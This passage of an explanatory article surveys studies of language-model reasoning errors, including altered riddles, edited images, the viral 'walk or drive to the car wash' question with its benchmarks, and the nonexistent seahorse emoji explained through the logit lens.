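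Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested recall more directly. They took 25 classic puzzles, which the leading models solved almost perfectly, and wrote 149 altered versions with different answers. Accuracy on the altered versions was much lower:

| Model | Altered puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| o3 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% |
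| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 30% |

Some of these failures are less clear-cut than calling the boy's father his mother. In one altered puzzle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The usual answer is that the river was frozen, but in this version the day is hot and rainy. In a multiple-choice form, the solver has to choose whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely. The heat makes ice implausible, which leaves the bald dog, but many people would hesitate over that answer too.

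Reasoning seems to reduce these errors. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. Both failed on 57 puzzles. Since these are different models, reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried adding instructions, such as not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions. This raised accuracy across five open models by 5 to 10 percentage points. The best of them, Qwen, went from 50% to 56%.

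### A dog with five legs

A model's recall can also override what is in a picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited images of familiar things, giving dogs a fifth leg, birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked five models that accept images, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, to count the legs or stripes, using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

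All five models were right every time on the unedited images. They averaged 17% correct across the edited images and a set of optical illusions and patterned grids. They did worst on animals, with 2% correct. Across all the tasks, 76% of their answers were the familiar ones, such as four legs for a dog. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

The perfect score on unedited images does not prove that the models could count, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without looking at its legs. The study contains two better tests of whether recall was responsible. In one, the researchers removed the background from the edited images. Average accuracy rose to 38%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%, so the background had evidently encouraged the familiar answer. But roughly a quarter of the answers were now wrong in some other way,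 so weak counting also contributed to the errors.

The other test used a probe, like the ones researchers used to find letter counts inside small models. Vo and colleagues trained it on the output of image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. The probe got the leg question right 95% of the time. The encoders' output therefore contained the information about the extra leg, whether or not the rest of the model could use it.

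Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference. Showing them examples of other animals with extra legs did not help, and some reasoning models wrote that the examples might not be valid. When o4-mini had software tools to crop and enlarge the image, it used them for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 25%. The researchers later found similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok 4.

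One task suggests that models can follow a pattern they have never seen before. Vo and colleagues drew new grids in which the number of circles or lines per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. When they asked about that cell, the models were right 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers gave the number that would have fit the pattern. Because the grids were new, the models must have inferred that number from the grid itself rather than recalled it from training.

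### People and models of 2026

People also miss altered wording. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. As in the surgeon error, the answer comes from a well-known story and the changed detail goes unnoticed.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one original riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over. The two versions are a minimal pair, meaning two questions that differ in one fact that changes the right answer.

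Nine models answered every question ten times. The researchers also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, who each wrote answers to three originals and three altered versions. Their scores provide a human baseline, showing how people do on the same questions under very similar conditions.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
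| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

People often took the original riddles literally and missed the trick, whereas 91% of the models' errors on the altered versions came from answering as if there were still a trick. The wording may encourage this, because many of the altered riddles still end with "How is that possible?", which implies that something needs explaining. But people mostly gave the plain answer to the same altered riddles.

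The comparison isn't entirely even, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen many of the originals in training. Someone who has never heard the egg riddle can't be misled by remembering its solution. The Moses question is a fairer parallel in this respect, since it only misleads people who know the story. The Princeton test therefore shows that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals, but not how people who do know them would perform.

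To check whether the models remembered the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original and asked for the rest, word for word. All nine completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in the similarity between the model's text and the original was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that memory of the original contributes to wrong answers on altered riddles.

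A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the originals almost word for word, yet Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Claude only 35%. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models ran in reasoning mode, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others at their default settings. Some of the difference between Gemini's and Claude's scores could therefore come from those defaults. All nine models predate GPT-6, and the test does not show how any of them would have done with reasoning turned on.

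## Walking to the car wash

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin posted a question about getting a car washed at a car wash 50 metres away. It ended, "Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Kévin tried the question on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that the post then reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments.

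The motoring site MotorBiscuit also tried a version of the question. ChatGPT replied "definitely walk" and explained that walking would take about 30 seconds, while starting, moving and parking the car would probably take longer. That is a sensible comparison of two ways for a person to get there, but the car also has to be there to be washed.

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two reactions on social media. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent. Others blamed the people asking, and one called the question a "stupid and unclear example". If the sceptics are right, models should fail often on this question and others like it. If the question is at fault, people should find it unclear too, and models should do well once someone supplies the missing information.

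### Opper's test of 53 models

Opper, a company that sells developers access to many models through one service, tested the question within days. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that each model received the question with no other instructions and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times.

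| Right answers in ten runs | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 with reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

The repeated runs showed that some correct first answers were lucky. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the single run and "walk" in all ten that followed. Its explanation for "drive" had nothing to do with where the car was. The explanation was that walking burns calories, producing food uses energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. The later answers gave the same argument but reached the opposite conclusion.

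Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the models failing this question were typically small ones or ones with reasoning switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 answered correctly eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Sonar Reasoning Pro failed every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and very cheap model, always answered correctly.

For a human baseline, the data company Rapidata put the same question and the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than that. GPT-5 scored almost the same as the human group, with seven out of ten, but its score reflects different answers across repeated runs, whereas each person answered once. The survey therefore cannot show whether any individual would change their answer if asked again. It also does not explain why more than a quarter of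 people chose "walk".

Opper has a commercial interest in these results. Its post recommends "context engineering", which means supplying a model with examples and background information, and Opper sells tools for doing that. The company published the data from every run, so others can check the counts. The post also suggests that models which fail here will struggle with real business tasks, but it bases this on a single question.

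### How distance changes the answer

Sonar's energy argument shows that a model can say "drive" without taking the car into account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, set out to measure how often right answers of this sort are misleading. They started with seven open models, for which they could read the probability of each answer directly. From these they calculated a score:

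s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

The score is zero when both answers are equally probable, positive when the model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. At 100 metres from the car wash, Qwen3.5-27B averaged +2.2, which means "walk" was about nine times as probable as "drive". Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six.

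The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both in this question and in one about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense for short trips and driving for long ones. Distance should not matter when the car needs washing. If the answer depended only on needing the car, the score's curve would be flat and below zero.

No model produced a flat curve. The car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores, only from a lower starting point. Li and colleagues summarise this as an approximate sum:

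s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee, distance) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant negative number that ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 depending on the model. The errand pushes the answer towards driving, but over short distances the preference for walking is usually stronger, so the result is still "walk".

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Favours driving to coffee from | Favours driving to car wash from |
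|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | not within 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, changing the errand from coffee to a car wash lowers the score by 3.5 for Qwen3-32B and by 3.0 for GPT-OSS-120B. The model that answers correctly is therefore no more sensitive to the errand than the one that fails. It has little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest drop in the score is enough to make it answer "drive".

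GPT-OSS-120B's results on other questions support this explanation. When the errand was replacing a flat tyre, it slightly favoured walking to a tyre shop 10 metres away. In Opper's test, which used different wording and let the model write out a reason, it chose "drive" only once in ten runs.

Li and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.80 between the curves, but this is weaker evidence than it may appear, because any two curves that both fall with distance are likely to correlate strongly. The stronger evidence is that six models changed their answer from "walk" to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the car had to be at the car wash at every distance.

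The scores also do not measure what advice a user would get, because the researchers made each model answer without writing any reasoning first. Under those conditions, GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would be unlikely to recommend in a normal conversation.

Models did better with some other conditions. In one test, the cheaper business did not offer the service the user needed, and five of six models chose the right business at every price difference. In another, the user had to get a heavy purchase home, and four of six models were right at every distance. The scores still changed with price or distance, but the condition usually shifted them enough to keep the answer right.

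### Asking the question with and without the condition

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday questions, to find out how common the problem is. In each of the main questions, a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated condition. The 14 models they tested answered an average of 84.2% of these correctly. When the condition was that something had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash, the average fell to 61.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%. For the other kinds of condition, such as a shop being closed or a tool being unsuitable, averages ranged from 82% to 93%.

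These questions have the same weakness as the original, since a model that always picks the more cautious option would get them right. HOB also includes versions in which the condition no longer applies, such as walking to the car wash to buy a gift card. But most of those versions change much more than the condition, and they differ from the originals by ten words on average, so something else in the wording could change a model's answer.

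The researchers therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the right answer, because only the lamp is light enough to carry. The two versions of a question never differ in length by more than two words. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the answer for the pair to be included. Ten models then answered every version seven times, choosing between two options.

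The main measure is selectivity:

S = P(drive-type answer when the condition applies) − P(same answer when it does not)

A "drive-type" answer is the one that would satisfy the condition, whether or not the question involves driving. GPT-5.4 gave that answer 92% of the time when the condition applied and 31% of the time when it did not, so S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always answered "drive" would have a perfect score on the original car wash question, but its S would be 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a model that always answered "walk".

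| | Condition applies | Condition removed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
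| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

The first two columns give the probability of a drive-type answer, rounded to two decimal places.

On CORE-100, every model made more errors when the condition was absent than when it applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually acted as if a condition applied when it did not. It would rank first if only the questions with a condition counted, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. The viral screenshots show only the error that was less common on the benchmark, in which a model overlooks a condition that applies.

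The models still had trouble with questions like the car wash one. In the 16 pairs where something had to be at the destination, they gave the right answer 73% of the time when the condition applied, compared with 92% or more for every other type of question. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, and on average the models said "drive" only 46% of the time.

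Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human figures are probably somewhat too high, because they used the same ratings to choose the benchmark's questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters is also well within the margin of error. In addition, the benchmark forces a chatbot to choose between two possibilities, whereas in a normal conversation it can mention both.

Automated grading can distort such results. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers and told it about the original condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the condition had been removed. It graded every answer correctly without that information.

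### Instructions that correct the answer

Jo, an independent researcher, noticed that an interview coaching product called InterviewMate answered "drive" when other chatbots said "walk". To find out why, Jo tested parts of InterviewMate's instructions separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question that put the car wash 100 metres away. The most effective part was STAR, a method job applicants use to structure their answers. It made the model write out the situation, task, action and result before giving its advice.

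A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), repeated the STAR test on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then placed the same method inside InterviewMate's full instructions, which were more than 60 lines long.

| Model | Instructions | "Drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
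| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR | 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR within the full instructions, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STAR within the full instructions, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

Jo attributes the effect of STAR to the "task" step. In all 17 correct answers from Sonnet 4.5, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it had described the task as getting the person there. Writing a task description that mentions the car makes the model more likely to answer "drive".

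The full instructions also told the model to lead with specifics and keep its answers short. Jo thinks this made the model state a conclusion before working through the steps. In one separate trial, the reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, pointed out that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That example illustrates the explanation but does not prove it. The longer instructions changed many things at once, including telling the model to play a job candidate, and Jo did not test the order of reasoning and conclusion separately. The follow-up also did not include a test of Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score came from the method rather than the newer model.

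Jo tested only a question whose right answer was "drive." All 100 replies from Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving because the car had to be there. But the test cannot show whether STAR would also make the model recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car.

Li and colleagues tested three other instructions for this side effect, each on four models. One, which resembles STAR's task step, told the model to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. Only one of the 12 combinations, the goal instruction on DeepSeek R1, produced a statistically reliable improvement, raising S by 0.04. The models had limited room to improve when the condition applied, because all four already scored at least 0.87.

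Some instructions made answers worse in ways that a test without paired questions would have missed. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made almost no difference when the condition applied, but led to more drive-type answers when the condition didn't apply. A fourth instruction asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, although the model's score on questions with a condition hardly changed.

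### Knowing a condition and applying it

Models that say "walk" seem to know that a car must be at the car wash. After each wrong answer, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no other instructions, Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 95% of cases. The follow-up question reveals the problem, so this result shows only that the model can use the fact after a hint.

Jo compares this to the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a program to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions, which meant working out both what an action changes and what it doesn't. Walking to the car wash changes where the person is but not where the car is. It also doesn't change the price of petrol or the colour of the house, and listing every unchanged fact for every action would be hopeless. The program needs a way to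 pick out the few facts that matter.

The comparison is loose because a language model does not work from a list of logical statements, but the model also has to use a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. In CORE-100, adding a clause that stated the condition raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.80 to 0.97 and GPT-5.4's from 0.92 to 0.97. An irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference.

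In July 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues examined the same gap in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They wrote 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning problems but are impossible to carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request contains numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan.

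The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did so 54.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models stayed below 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did. Some models recognised the problem but supplied the plan anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of its responses.

Wu and colleagues took replies of that kind from four models and asked again about only the underlying fact, without the planning task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. They conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but that the wording of the task keeps them from applying it. They tested only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so their results do not show that a model has the knowledge when it misses the problem entirely.

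The low scores also do not measure how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the requests to make a strong model fail and kept the versions that worked best. They also found that a general instruction to check whether a task is feasible raised the scores considerably. But all their requests were impossible, so a model that became too quick to reject ordinary requests would also have scored higher. Li and colleagues designed their paired questions to detect this problem.

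### Whether the question is unclear

The question omits the car's location. Someone might have left the car at the car wash earlier, which would make walking there sensible. Asking "walk or drive?" also suggests that both are real options, so a cooperative listener may look for a situation in which they are. Claude Opus 4.5's answer to Opper was to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there.

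If the car were at the car wash, the user could drive there only in a second car. Including driving as an option therefore implies that the car is with the user.

Jo's experiment tests the objection more directly. In one set of instructions, Jo told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and that the car, a 2022 Honda Civic, was parked in the driveway. The share of correct answers rose from 0% to 30%. Missing information therefore explains some of the errors, but the model still recommended walking in most of the trials in which it had the car's location.

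The reasons the models gave support the same conclusion, since few of them suggest that a model had assumed the car was somewhere else. Jo estimates that about 70% of the wrong answers treated the question as one about distance, and about 20% added arguments about fuel or the environment. The remaining 10% mentioned that the car had to be there but still recommended walking. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly said that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but chose "walk". A model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its answer.

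The human results give the objection some support. In Rapidata's survey, 28.5% of people chose "walk", though they may have been answering quickly rather than imagining a car that was already at the car wash. Li and colleagues' rewritten version of the question was also among 15 scenarios that failed validation for CORE-100, possibly because raters disagreed about the answer or found the wording unnatural.

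Ambiguity in the original question cannot explain GPT-5.4's errors on the pairs that qualified. At least four of five people agreed on what to do in each version, but the model still missed more than half of the conditions in the questions most like the car wash.

A chatbot could also ask where the car is. Hay and Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, doubt that users would want chatbots to do this routinely, since constant questions would soon annoy them. In this case, the chatbot could answer without asking, by recommending driving and adding that walking is fine if the car is already at the car wash.

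### Later models and a famous question

In May 2026, a blogger repeated an earlier test and reported in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that most models still failed. Li and colleagues' results from July are more mixed. Two models always answered questions of this type correctly, while GPT-5.4 was right less than half the time. None of these tests includes GPT-6.

The original question has also become less useful for testing newer models. Danilevsky said it no longer works because models have learned it from the internet. When Opper later put the question to a panel of models, one correctly voted to take the car but cited the published test, including the names of models that had passed, so it may have looked up the answer.

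New questions avoid this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 easy questions modelled on errors that had spread on social media. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Most of the remaining errors involved images, and only 16 of the questions test common sense about the physical world, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well models handle errands like the car wash.

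## The seahorse emoji that does not exist

On September 6, 2025, the X user @arm1st1ce posted a screenshot of ChatGPT's reply to the question "Is there a seahorse emoji?" There isn't one, but ChatGPT typically said yes, showed a different animal, pointed out the mistake and tried again. In one reply that a user copied to a forum, GPT-5 showed a unicorn, a dragon, merpeople, a shrimp, a horse and a jellyfish, and presented several of them as the correct answer.

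Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports that the screenshot drew more than 16,000 likes in a month. It also cites a post showing the error from October 8, 2024, almost eleven months before the error became famous. That post got eight likes in a year. Claude and Gemini also made the same error.

The chatbot wrongly claims that the emoji exists, then repeatedly fails to write it. Theia Vogel, who writes about language models and whose explanation many others have repeated, also tested the first error separately by asking models for only a yes or no, which gave them no chance to make the second. nyxt's *Investigating Why LLMs Falsely Claim a Seahorse Emoji Exists* quotes the question and Vogel's conclusion that language models "really think" there is such an emoji.

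### A false memory that people share

Many people also remember a seahorse emoji, usually small, with a curled tail and facing left. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) explains that phones never had an official one. Unicode, the standard that defines which characters computers can display, has never included it, and neither did the early Japanese phone sets from SoftBank (1997) and NTT DoCoMo (1999). Emojipedia calls the memory a Mandela effect, which is a shared false memory. The term comes from the many people who remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013.

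Some people are so sure the seahorse emoji once existed that they want it back. A petition called *Reinstate the Seahorse Emoji to Our Keyboards* asks the Unicode Consortium, which runs the emoji standard, to restore it. Not everyone shares this memory, though. In *Seahorse Emoji* (2022), a post on Apple's support forum, an iPhone owner complained that the seahorse was missing even though Apple had added animals such as the cockroach.

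The Unicode Consortium declined a proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018. Under its rules, nobody can resubmit a declined emoji for four years, but that period is long over and Emojipedia knows of no serious attempt since. The nine additions the consortium listed for version 18.0, the 2026 edition, include a pickle, a lighthouse and a monarch butterfly.

One much older device, a 1988 Toshiba word processor, did have a seahorse. Matt Sephton, who researches the history of emoji, found it in the manual and described it in *Long time no sea* (2026). It replaces the dragon among the zodiac animals because the Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child". Emojipedia doubts that this obscure machine is the source of people's memories of a seahorse emoji.

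In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Vogel offers two explanations for why models make the mistake too. Models may have learned it from people who wrote about the emoji as if it existed, or people and models may have reached the same conclusion independently because Unicode has so many other sea animals that a seahorse seems likely. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the passage, in which Vogel does not choose between them.

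A lesser-known example gives some support to the second explanation, though it is only a single Reddit post. Two days after the famous screenshot, a user got a similar reply by asking for a dragonfly emoji, which doesn't exist either. Far fewer people claim to remember a dragonfly emoji, so the model had fewer false claims to learn from. It is reasonable to guess that either emoji exists, but the list of approved emoji is partly arbitrary, and a model couldn't work out from any rule that it includes a cockroach but no seahorse. In this respect the error resembles the wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied.

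### From "seahorse plus emoji" to a fish

Vogel's explanation of the second error starts with the last step of text prediction, in which the model turns a list of numbers into a probability for each token. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a short version that it credits to Brian Huang. To write "hello", a model has to build a list of numbers similar to the one for "hello" in its output layer. To write a fish emoji, it builds a list that is something like "fish" plus "emoji", which closely matches one in the output layer.

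For the seahorse, the model builds "seahorse" plus "emoji" in the same way. The output layer compares this list with the list for every token it has, by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results:

score(token) = h · u(token)

Here h is the list the model has built, and u(token) is the output layer's list for that token. The model then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, with each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score.

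To illustrate the next step with a made-up example, suppose each list has three numbers, for "emoji", "sea" and "horse", and h is (2, 1, 1). The number for "emoji" is 2 because the reply's last words lead up to an emoji. Suppose also that the model has only three tokens to choose from.

| Token | List | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 42% |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 42% |
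| The word "seahorse" | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 16% |

A seahorse emoji would have the list (1, 1, 1) and a score of 4, making it the most probable token at 53%. Without it, the other three tokens share the full 100%, with the fish and the horse equally likely. Real models use thousands of numbers and have many thousands of tokens in their vocabulary, but they also have to choose from the tokens they have. If a model outputs the fish, nothing in the output shows that it is a substitute.

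Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, compares this to a translator who meets a French word with no English equivalent and writes the nearest English word without telling the reader. Spicker places the gap in the model's vocabulary, but it is more accurate to place it in Unicode, which has never had a seahorse emoji. Many tokenizers can build a character from smaller pieces, so a model can write an emoji that has no token of its own, but no combination of pieces would produce a seahorse.

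The fish emoji is part of the input for the next step, and the model can identify it, so the model will probably correct itself with something like "wait, that's a fish". But the reply still says that a seahorse emoji exists, and in ordinary writing the right answer usually follows a correction. The model therefore continues with something like "here is the real one", combines "seahorse" and "emoji" again, and produces the emoji of another animal.

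Spicker argues that the model's knowledge is correct and only its output fails, so this isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense and more factual training would not help. That is true of the choice of the fish, but not of the earlier claim, "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji," which is a false statement of fact. A model that reliably answered no would have no need to generate one.

### Looking inside with the logit lens

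The evidence for "seahorse" plus "emoji" comes from a method called the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A model normally applies its output layer only once, after the last of its other layers. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the numbers in the middle of the stack, as if the model had stopped there:

lens(z) = softmax(W · Norm(z))

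Here, z is the list of numbers after some layer, Norm rescales it as the model would at the end, W contains the output layer's list of numbers for each token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. This gives a ranking of likely next tokens for every layer. Datta and colleagues used the same idea to follow letter counts through small models.

The rankings often make sense well before the final layer. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 models four words with their translations and a fifth without one. In intermediate layers, the logit lens already showed tokens that fitted the context. The method is still in use. To detect hallucinations, *TriLens* (2026) measures how widely the probabilities are spread at each layer.

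According to Spicker, Vogel found a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" in the model's late layers. This is good evidence that the concept was present shortly before the model wrote the wrong animal. It also makes it less likely that the model simply confused a seahorse with a fish from the start.

The evidence is limited because the logit lens requires access to a model's internal numbers. Of the model families Spicker lists (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3), only Llama gives outsiders that access. The explanation for ChatGPT, which produced the famous screenshot, is inferred from similar behaviour.

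The logit lens can also mislead. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call it useful but "often brittle". They instead train a small translation step for each layer, which is applied before reading out the tokens, and found this more reliable on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Anthropic's more recent J-Lens also tries to correct for early layers that store information in a different form from the last one, but its success is disputed. The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the logit lens beat it in 33 of 34 layers across two small models. The seahorse result is less affected by this problem because it comes from late layers, whose numbers are closer to the form that the output layer takes as input.

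A more serious gap is the lack of a causal test. In its teaching material, the Bau Lab at Northeastern University asks students to design experiments that would rule out other explanations for what a logit lens shows, including an accident of tokenization. A researcher could test the seahorse case by removing the "emoji" part from the late layers and checking whether the model then writes the word "seahorse". Venkatesh did something similar for repeated words by switching off one component, but no such experiment appears in the published summaries of Vogel's analysis.

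Know Your Meme describes a competing explanation that does involve tokenization. On September 7, 2025, Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen proposed that ChatGPT splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", and that "sea" leads it to the tropical fish emoji. The dragonfly example can't test this explanation, because "dragonfly" is a compound too. A missing emoji whose name is a single token would be a better test, because if the loop still appeared, the split could not be its cause.

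### Why some replies stop and others go on

After each wrong emoji, a reply can continue with another attempt or with a correction that no seahorse emoji exists. Because of sampling, the same model can produce either. If the chance of a correction were 30% after every wrong emoji, about 17% of replies would continue without one after five attempts (0.7⁵), and about 3% after ten.

The chance that a chatbot admits the seahorse emoji doesn't exist probably changes with each failed attempt. Each failure adds evidence to the text that there is no such emoji, which should make an admission more likely. But a long run of attempts and corrections also sets a pattern, and language models tend to continue patterns. Which effect is stronger may depend on the model and the wording so far. No published experiment seems to have measured this, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

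The recorded replies vary. When one user asked Claude 4 for the emoji, it offered a unicorn and an octopus, then said it didn't think a seahorse emoji existed. A reply from November 2025 on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, includes dozens of animals and symbols. At one point it gives its "final answer" as U+1F9AB, the code for the beaver emoji.

Chatbots sometimes admit that the emoji doesn't exist and then take it back. When the same user asked Claude, "Are you sure there's no emoji?", it replied that there was one after all and produced a wave and a seal. Another person asked ChatGPT why language models make this mistake. ChatGPT gave a sensible explanation, but then added as a "fun fact" that Unicode does have a seahorse and went into the loop.

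Reasoning mode can help because the model can try, fail and correct itself before it writes the visible answer. One user reported that GPT-5 took nearly two minutes in this mode to conclude that the emoji didn't exist. Training a model on its own replies might also help. During pretraining, a model mostly predicts text that people wrote, so it gets little practice at detecting when it can describe something but can't write it.

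### Why viewers saw a breakdown

Many viewers described the loop in emotional terms. A Reddit post from February 2025 called it "ChatGPT's existential crisis over emoji", and an earlier poster felt sorry for "the poor bot" and found it unusually frustrated. Wired-Gov's *The Seahorse Emoji Mystery* includes the line "We thought we broke ChatGPT" in its account of two learners who shared the prompt with their course groups.

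The interruptions, apologies and promises to get it right "this time" make the chatbot's reply look like the speech of a person under stress. The model learned such phrases from people, who often use them under stress. Someone who couldn't find an emoji would search the keyboard silently and report the result, but a chatbot without reasoning mode has to make every attempt in the text that the user sees.

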